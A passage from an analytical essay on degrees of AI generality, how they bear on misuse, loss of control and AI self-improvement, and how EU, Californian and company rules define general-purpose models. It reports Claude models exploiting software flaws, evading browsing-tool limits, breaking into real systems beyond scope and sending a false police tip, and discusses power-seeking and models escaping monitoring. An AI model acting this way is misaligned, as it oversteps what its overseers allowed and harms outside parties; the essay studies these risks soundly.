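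In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Kearns proved that no method relying only on statistics of this kind can learn such rules efficiently. But a learner that treats each observation as an equation can find even a large set after little more than a hundred observations. So two learners that can both compute every rule may differ enormously in what they can learn in a week, and this difference is a matter of degree.

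Deutsch could answer that a universal explainer would eventually invent the method with equations, as people did. That may be true, but "eventually" sets no time limit, so no failure could show that a system was not universal. Even if there is a threshold in what minds can eventually explain, they could still have any degree of generality in what they can do within a lifetime.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing view of generality. The AI behind the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture invented a new kind of code, but there is little evidence that AI can pose important problems. Deutsch would have to say either that AI has crossed the threshold or that it produced these results without any explanatory creativity. He could point out that a proof isn't always an explanation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example, because it left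 mathematicians not knowing why the theorem is true.

### The argument from chimpanzees

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, instead argues from biology, roughly as follows.

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago. Our brains are about three times as large as theirs but have much the same structure.
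2. People can farm, do mathematics and fly to the Moon, and chimpanzees can do none of these things.
3. Evolution had too little time to build a separate mechanism for each of these abilities, and could not have selected for spaceflight anyway.
4. The changes must therefore have improved something that all these abilities share, a common core of general ability.

If this is right, AI might also improve gradually for a long time and then become much better at nearly everything once developers find the core.

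The third step is quite a persuasive argument against separate mechanisms. But a common core could still come in degrees, and the argument works only if the large difference in achievement reflects a similarly large difference in the minds. There are two objections to this last premise.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, which would have helped them little in leaving offspring. Their poor results therefore don't show how well a brain of that size could do if evolution had selected for those abilities. Once such abilities began to matter for our ancestors, they could improve quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so Christiano expects them to build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first.

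That is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a jump. Developers can aim at the right target and still lack one important idea, as with the NOT gate.

The other reply is that culture explains much of the difference. No individual could get to the Moon without knowledge that many generations had built up. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching somebody. Older children would have done better on everything, but they would also have learned more from other people.

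A small improvement in learning from others can make a very large difference over time. Suppose a population starts with 100 techniques, and in each generation it forgets some and invents others in proportion to how many it has. If the total shrinks by 1% per generation, practically nothing remains after a thousand generations, but if it grows by 1%, the population has about two million techniques. The threshold is in what the population accumulates, and the individuals on either side of it could be almost equally clever.

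If AI models had a common ability behind their performance on different tests, their scores should rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that a single underlying factor could account for 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. Among four models released from September 2024 on, that share fell to 64%, as models that reason at length pulled ahead on some tests more than others.

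Four models are far too few to show that the common factor is breaking up. The 92% isn't strong evidence of a core either. Newer models are usually better at everything because developers give them more data and computation, and this alone would make the scores rise together.

### How gradual progress can cause a sudden change

Nearly all the criteria for generality can be met to varying degrees. The table shows what can vary and how a small improvement could have a large effect.

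| Criterion | What varies by degree | When a small improvement has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | the share of tasks a system can do | when each job needs many skills at once |
| Transfer | how much earlier learning helps in a new domain | when a general method replaces memorised cases |
| Learning without retraining | how much practice a skill takes, and how long it lasts | when learning becomes faster than the job changes |
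| Autonomous goal pursuit | how long a task the system can finish | when one mistake can ruin a long task |
| Open-endedness | how long the system keeps producing new and learnable things | when each discovery leads to more than one other |

Self-set goals are the main exception to generality being a matter of degree, since a system that adopts even one final goal of its own already has them. Efficiency at learning new skills is easy to grade in theory but hard to quantify. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the uncomputable parts of Chollet's formula for this efficiency with comparisons between programs drawn as diagrams. This gives a usable number, but only for tasks that a system can solve by writing such a program.

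For breadth, suppose there are 20 skills and one job for every possible combination of ten. A system with 15 of the skills can do only 1.6% of the jobs. With 18 it can do 24%, with 19 it can do half, and with all 20 it can do every one. An employer could see hardly any benefit from the first 15 skills and then a lot from the last five, even if the system acquired the skills at a steady rate.

Long tasks are similar. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a 100-step task, raising a system's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its completion rate from 37% to about 90%.

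With continual learning, the threshold can be sharp. If the rules of a job change every four weeks, an assistant that takes five weeks to learn them is never competent, while one that takes three weeks is competent a quarter of the time.

Some apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues examined abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, and found that many of the jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. But partial credit isn't always the better measure, because a user who needs a working password gets no benefit from one with a single wrong character.

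A sudden improvement in transfer can also be real. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on about 30% of the possible sums. It soon memorised those but got nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, its score on the others rose abruptly to almost 100%. The researchers examined its weights and found that a general method of addition had been developing gradually while the network still relied on its memorised answers. They could track this because they had worked out exactly how the network added, which nobody can yet do for most of what a large language model has learned.

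## Which criteria matter for which risks

Whether a sudden gain in ability is dangerous depends on the ability and the harm in question. People can misuse an AI system. A system can also do things that the people responsible for it don't want and can't stop, which is usually called loss of human control. And AI can speed up its own development, leaving less time to prevent misuse or loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly divides the worst cases into chemical and biological weapons, misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) and the automation of AI research.

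| Risk | What can be enough for serious harm | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | high capability at one harmful task | breadth, and autonomy to work at scale |
| Loss of human control | long pursuit of a goal, by a system capable enough to get round the people trying to stop it | breadth, transfer and lasting learning |
| Faster AI development | high capability at AI research | choosing research questions without people |

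### Misuse by people

People can misuse even a narrow system with no autonomy. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. The criminals had used AI to imitate the colleagues' faces and voices. Such software only copies how people look and sound, and the criminals did all the planning.

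Another case harmed nobody. A small American drug company had a program that proposed new molecules but couldn't hold a conversation or form a plan. It normally scored toxic molecules low. To prepare a talk on security, the company's researchers reversed the scoring so that the program looked for toxicity. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent. The researchers made none of them, and in 2022 they published a warning.

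It also couldn't have made the substances, which takes quite different skills. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* points out that someone with enough money could already hire chemists to develop a weapon, but that it is hard to find a team and persuade them to do something so clearly illegal. A system that had all the team's skills and did not refuse would remove that obstacle. A narrow tool is enough for a criminal who lacks only one of the skills a crime requires, but a criminal who has none of them needs a broad system. Breadth therefore seems to matter most for how many people could commit a crime, while capability matters more for how bad the worst crime could be.

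Breadth also makes misuse harder to prevent, because the developer of a broad system can't list in advance everything people might do with it. Autonomy affects the scale of misuse. A fraudster who personally conducts every conversation can deal with only a few victims a day, but one with a thousand agents doesn't have that limit.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger of losing control is greatest when an AI system combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In March 2025, Aguirre thought that only people had all three.

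*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, ranks systems by how many of the properties they have. The least risky systems, such as auction-bidding bots, small language models and AlphaGo, have one. Systems with two are more useful but take a lot of effort to manage. Aguirre wants nobody to build a system with high levels of all three until they can guarantee it is safe.

The combination could matter more than its parts. Suppose a company uses an AI system to buy its supplies, and the system keeps buying something the company no longer wants. If the system needs approval for every purchase, the company can refuse. If it can only place orders, closing its account will stop it. If it isn't very capable, it might try to open another account, but the security staff would probably catch it. A system with all three properties could find another way to pay, persuade a supplier to extend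 credit, and outmatch the staff trying to stop it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith proposed a different set of three conditions in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, based on a model of the world.
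- Strategic awareness means that this model represents, fairly accurately, what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith argued that power is useful for almost any objective. A system that meets all three conditions and has an objective its developers didn't intend may therefore have a reason to acquire power and avoid being switched off.

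These conditions don't include generality. A system that was excellent at persuasion and computer security but very poor at poetry and medicine could meet all three. Carlsmith's version seems better because a system threatens human control when it has many ways to gain power, and most human abilities contribute little to that. A system's total on the ten-ability score is therefore very weak evidence of whether people could stop it.

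Neither Aguirre nor Carlsmith requires the system to choose its own final goal. A goal that somebody gave it is enough if the plan for reaching that goal includes subgoals that nobody wanted.

### Taking one property away

If the danger comes from a combination of properties, removing any one of them should make a system much safer. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would lack autonomy, as would the passive oracles that Aguirre recommends. A system that only answers questions can't transfer money or copy itself to another computer.

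An oracle can still help someone who wants to do harm, and it keeps people in control only if they really make the decisions. A manager who has to approve 500 of its recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably accept nearly all of them. The company would then do almost everything the oracle recommends, even though the oracle formally has no autonomy.

Removing generality instead would leave an autonomous but narrow system, like the auction bot. Some systems of this kind have escaped their makers' control. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had intended and slowed or crashed an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. But the program could get in only through a few weaknesses and couldn't look for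 new ones. Programmers worked out how to block those weaknesses within days.

An autonomous narrow system can do a lot of damage before anybody stops it, but people can usually stop it once they understand how it works. A system that could use what it learned about one weakness to find another would be much harder to stop. For the risk of lasting loss of control, transfer and fast learning probably matter more than the number of things a system can already do.

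### Adding autonomy later

Many people doubt that a general system would stay passive for long, because they expect somebody to add autonomy. Aguirre himself gave a 90% chance that AI's ability to act in pursuit of goals would reach human level through known techniques, such as software wrapped around a language model. Carlsmith thought that if systems meeting his three conditions became feasible by 2070, there was an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and use them. The agents of 2026 suggest that both were right, since companies now sell software that lets a model browse the web, send email and spend money.

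One reply is that an agent also needs accounts, passwords and a budget, which people can refuse to provide. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also see what its customers are doing and cut them off. This reply is good for models that stay on those servers but much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them and users can generally strip out the safety measures.

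Aguirre's alternative to AGI has a similar difficulty. He suggests combining several components, none of them close to AGI, into a system that is highly general and highly capable but strictly controllable. The system would already have two of the three properties, so its safety would depend on limits to what it could do alone. He wants those limits guaranteed, with a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Nobody can yet give a well-founded estimate of this kind for a large language model.

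### Unintended actions in 2026

Agents have already acted against their developers' wishes on real systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police in July, and nobody detected and reported it for two months.

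Anthropic judged the effects of these cases to be minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then stopped giving its models live web access in internal evaluations.

More serious incidents had happened in security exercises. In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

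In the four September cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The models kept working on the exercise when they should have stopped. The incidents therefore involved sustained pursuit of a given goal, but did not require initiative or self-set goals. They fall far short of a system that people can't switch off, but a definition of autonomy that required self-set goals would exclude all four.

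### Do skills spread further than good conduct?

Transfer makes a system more useful in new situations, but some of what it has learned may transfer better than the rest. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI system's capabilities would generalise further than its good conduct. He reasoned, roughly, that mistakes of fact and planning are corrected everywhere because they lead to failure. A bridge designed with bad physics, for example, falls down in any country. But a system that has learned a slightly wrong goal can pursue it perfectly well in a new situation, so nothing there corrects it.

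Researchers had already produced small examples of this problem, which they call goal misgeneralization. In experiments published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common.

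In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared the world with a player who knew the order, and it learned to follow that player. The researchers then substituted a player who visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed the new player, even though it lost points for each mistake.

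Unlike these programs, language models have read about honesty and cruelty in a wide range of settings, so they may have a concept of good conduct that applies to situations outside their safety training. Some evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. On a test in which the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas, misbehaviour fell to about zero. Giving good advice is a different task from behaving well, so the training did transfer. It also helped to train the models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

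Training the models on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. Developers who train models on familiar puzzles have the same problem.

But in December Lindsey (2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over on some tests, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Together they suggest that reasons and examples from varied situations transfer better than drilling on particular cases, but they don't show that the transfer is reliable.

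The security incidents support the worry more directly. Claude's skills from simulated exercises worked on the real internet, but it didn't become as careful as a real target required. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. More alignment training had reduced the biased reasoning behind such actions, so training can partly close the gap between a model's skills and its conduct. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better on real systems than the 30% suggests.

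Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the hardest version of this problem, in which an AI system has to behave well even when it has a real chance of succeeding at rogue behaviour. Developers can't safely give it that chance to see what it does, so they have to train and test it in safe situations and work out whether its behaviour will carry over to dangerous ones.

### Why the risk was low in the summer of 2026

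Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct for the models Anthropic had in July, but mainly because those models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training.

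They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

If this is right, the reassurance lasts only as long as the limits do. *Risk Report* itself lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow. Models may also become harder to monitor. Their written reasoning is one of the main things people check for signs of trouble, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing any. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might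 try to undermine human control. When a model does well on tests of good conduct, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to pass them.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Lasting learning makes even good tests less informative. Suppose testers run an assistant 3,000 times without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of this would be $0.999^{3000}\approx 5\%$, so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower, at least in situations like those they tried. But this result applies to the assistant as they tested it. If it then learns from one user for six months, it becomes a somewhat different system, so a million users would end up with a million different systems.

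Learning can do harm even when the training data is harmless. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary examples could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the model loses part of its good conduct. Developers would notice quickly if a model forgot how to program, because users would complain, but they might not notice for months that it had become more willing to help with a crime.

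A model's behaviour can change over a long session even when its weights are frozen. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the security incident, without the preceding hours of work, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. Something in the accumulated context had affected how the model read the evidence, and a ten-minute test could easily miss such an effect.

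Developers can retest a system after each update, as Cursor does before it releases a new version of its model, but this works best when everybody gets the same version. They could also test the learning process by giving many copies different experiences and checking how each one's behavior changes. Brockman may be right that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a file makes no difference to its generality, but it matters considerably for safety, because people can read and correct a file.

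Learning during use can also make a system safer. If an assistant remembers being told never to email customers without permission, its users don't have to repeat the instruction every day to keep it from making the same mistake.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Breadth matters least for the risk of AI self-improvement. A system that could only do AI research could still help build a successor that could do everything else. Autonomy isn't strictly necessary either. AlphaEvolve needs people to supply every problem, yet it has already made Google's computers more efficient. Aguirre describes AI self-improvement as the extreme form of a cycle that has already begun, in which models write training data for other models and build their own tools.

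Choosing what to work on matters more because waiting for people limits how much AI can speed up research as a whole, as Branwen argued about agents. If people need 20 days of a 100-day project to decide what to try and judge the results, an AI system that did everything else instantly would make the project only five times as fast. To speed it up further, the system would have to do the choosing and judging too. Open-endedness requires this ability, and current AI seems relatively weak at it, as the test-design results from Kinniment and colleagues suggest.

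Whether the process would then keep accelerating depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. The times are then 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and their total never reaches 48 months, so in theory any number of generations would fit into four years. But if the problems grow harder more quickly than AI's help improves, so that each generation takes 10% longer than the last, the tenth alone takes about 28 months.

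The first pattern couldn't continue forever, because new chips take years to develop and large training runs take time however clever the researchers are. But it could be dangerous even if it were brief. If several generations of AI appeared in one year, testers would have little time to examine each one, and an unnoticed fault in one generation's behavior could affect how it trained the next.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk of this kind was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, was a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research inside the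 company. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. Outsiders can't easily assess the evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

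## What laws and company policies count as general

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products. Of the five criteria, this definition is closest to breadth. A model doesn't have to learn during use or act on its own, so one that only answers questions could qualify. The Act doesn't explain what "significant generality" requires beyond a wide range of tasks, or how many tasks count as a wide range.

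Companies that offer such models in the EU must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Turning generality into a number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that it isn't feasible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do. They instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

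That is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model of that size reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

$$6\times 10^{9}\times 1.7\times 10^{13}\approx 10^{23}.$$

A model ten times as large reaches the same amount of training compute with a tenth of the text. By July 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

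The criterion includes the type of output because the Commission thinks no other medium gives a model as wide a range of abilities as language. A chess program that took $10^{24}$ operations to train therefore doesn't meet it. A program that only transcribes speech meets it because it produces text, but the guidelines exclude the program because it can do only one kind of task. They would also include an exceptionally general model below the compute threshold. In difficult cases, somebody still has to judge how wide a range of tasks the model can do, and the guidelines give no number for that. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

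The guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of pretraining through everything its provider later does to it. An assistant that learned separately from a million users might therefore still count as one model under the law, even if the million versions behaved quite differently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Teaching an assistant one office's habits would take far less, so a company that did only this would not take on those duties.

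### The test for systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model that counts as general under the first definition belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as AI improves.

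Compute is again a proxy for the actual test. The Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026), presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The 2026 amendments did not change this threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, banned systems that make non-consensual intimate material, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies.

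The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The factors in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of weights, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, how many tasks a model can do without further training, and how well it can learn new ones. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions autonomy and the tools a model can use, and the Commission says in its answers to common questions that either "can be decisive". The law therefore includes breadth, learning and autonomy, but doesn't specify how much of any of them is enough.

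More detailed criteria may take a while. An internal document cited in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) lists them as a low priority for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the higher priorities.

The Act also mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such a system works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the definition also covers systems with frozen weights.

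### California and Singapore

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, combines a test of generality with a higher compute threshold. It covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks, but only if training, including later fine-tuning, took more than $10^{26}$ operations. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

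The law covers autonomy through the harms it is meant to prevent, which include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. In either case, the harm must be catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Singapore's January 2026 framework is unusual because it defines the systems it covers by their autonomy. It applies to systems that plan over several steps and act with some independence. Raji and Bashir found no other formal governance framework specifically for such agents.

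### Company safety policies

AI companies' safety policies mostly cover specific dangerous capabilities rather than generality. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would create intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. A company can test for this by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many in each group succeed.

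The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company and version | Dangers with thresholds | Autonomy in the company's first version | Autonomy in this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | a category of its own | a topic for research, with no thresholds |
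| Anthropic, February 2026 | chemical and biological weapons, automated research, sabotage | one of the triggers for stricter safeguards | part of the description of systems that could commit sabotage |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | a category of its own | no category of its own, but separate levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |

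All three companies first treated autonomy as a danger in itself, then covered most of it under more specific dangers, especially AI research. For example, OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. The higher threshold includes a model that produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Reaching either threshold would probably take sustained work on long tasks, but OpenAI measures the model's effect on research rather than its autonomy.

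This approach fits the risks better than a test of generality would. The drug company's program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was far too narrow to count as a general-purpose model under EU law, but a threshold for chemical weapons could apply to something like it. However, somebody has to think of each danger beforehand. A test of breadth is cruder, but it can cover a model whose most dangerous ability nobody has thought to look for.

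### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, using the definition in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That test doesn't measure generality, since a narrow product could pass it by being profitable enough.

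OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel did so. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI.

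In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the payments continue until 2030, up to a maximum total, however far OpenAI's technology advances. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived. A definition from a company that profits from the answer is less suitable as a public standard, though it may still be right. Giving the final decision to the expert panel instead of OpenAI solved part of this problem. But in their announcement, the companies didn't say what test the experts would apply, which is what experts disagree about most.

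### How well compute tracks generality

Compute is a fairly good rough guide to the breadth of language models, because models that train on more text of every kind can usually do more kinds of task. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. A developer could also make a model do badly on a test, while the number of chips used and how long they ran are harder to disguise.

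But the amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If better methods cut it to a third every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today could be matched with about $1.1\times 10^{25}$ in two years and $3.7\times 10^{24}$ in three, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counts operations as California's law does, those models aren't "frontier models" under that law, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the reports required for each new frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so its rules may still cover them.

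The same threshold also covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass $10^{25}$ within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it to $10^{26}$ would spare them, but it would also remove the presumption for most of the Claude models Kaplan described. If some of the best models use less compute than some ordinary ones, no single threshold can include all the best models and exclude all the ordinary ones.

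In principle, the Act still covers an advanced model below the compute threshold, because coverage ultimately depends on capability. But under the guidelines, only compute currently triggers the duty to notify the Commission (apart from a similar rule for modified models), so the Commission might have to find such a model itself.

Training compute also doesn't account for what happens to a model after training. Changing the harness, for example, greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any more training. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warned that compute might quickly become "a poor proxy for risk".

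A compute threshold still seems useful for deciding which developers have to test their models, as long as regulators lower it as methods improve and have another way to catch efficient models that fall below it. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a model is general or dangerous.

### What other rules would have to measure

A rule based on breadth would need a list of tasks and a passing score, and both would go out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Companies have since stopped reporting their scores, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A passing score of 80% would have picked out the leading models in 2023 but would hardly have distinguished between models two years later.

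Regulators could combine many tests instead. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that Anthropic used in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. The method uses the available scores to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, on one scale. New tests can replace old ones without restarting the scale, and a model doesn't have to take every test. But the result measures capability at least as much as breadth, and the choice of tests would have legal consequences. On the ten-ability test, for example, merging the two kinds of long-term memory would lift GPT-5 above a legal threshold of 60%.

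METR's time horizon is the obvious measure of autonomy for a law to use, but the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to tell whether the model was above or below a legal threshold of 24 hours. Autonomy also depends on the harness, tools and permissions that a user adds later. A regulator would have to test each model in the best harness available, or regulate the finished agent and the company that runs it. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has warned that evaluations of AI capabilities in general are "not on track" for the role they would have under such rules.

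Learning would be the hardest to regulate, because inspectors would have to keep testing a system for as long as it was in use, comparing copies that had worked for different users with a fresh one. They would also need to see what each copy had learned from, which in an office could include confidential contracts and employees' private messages.
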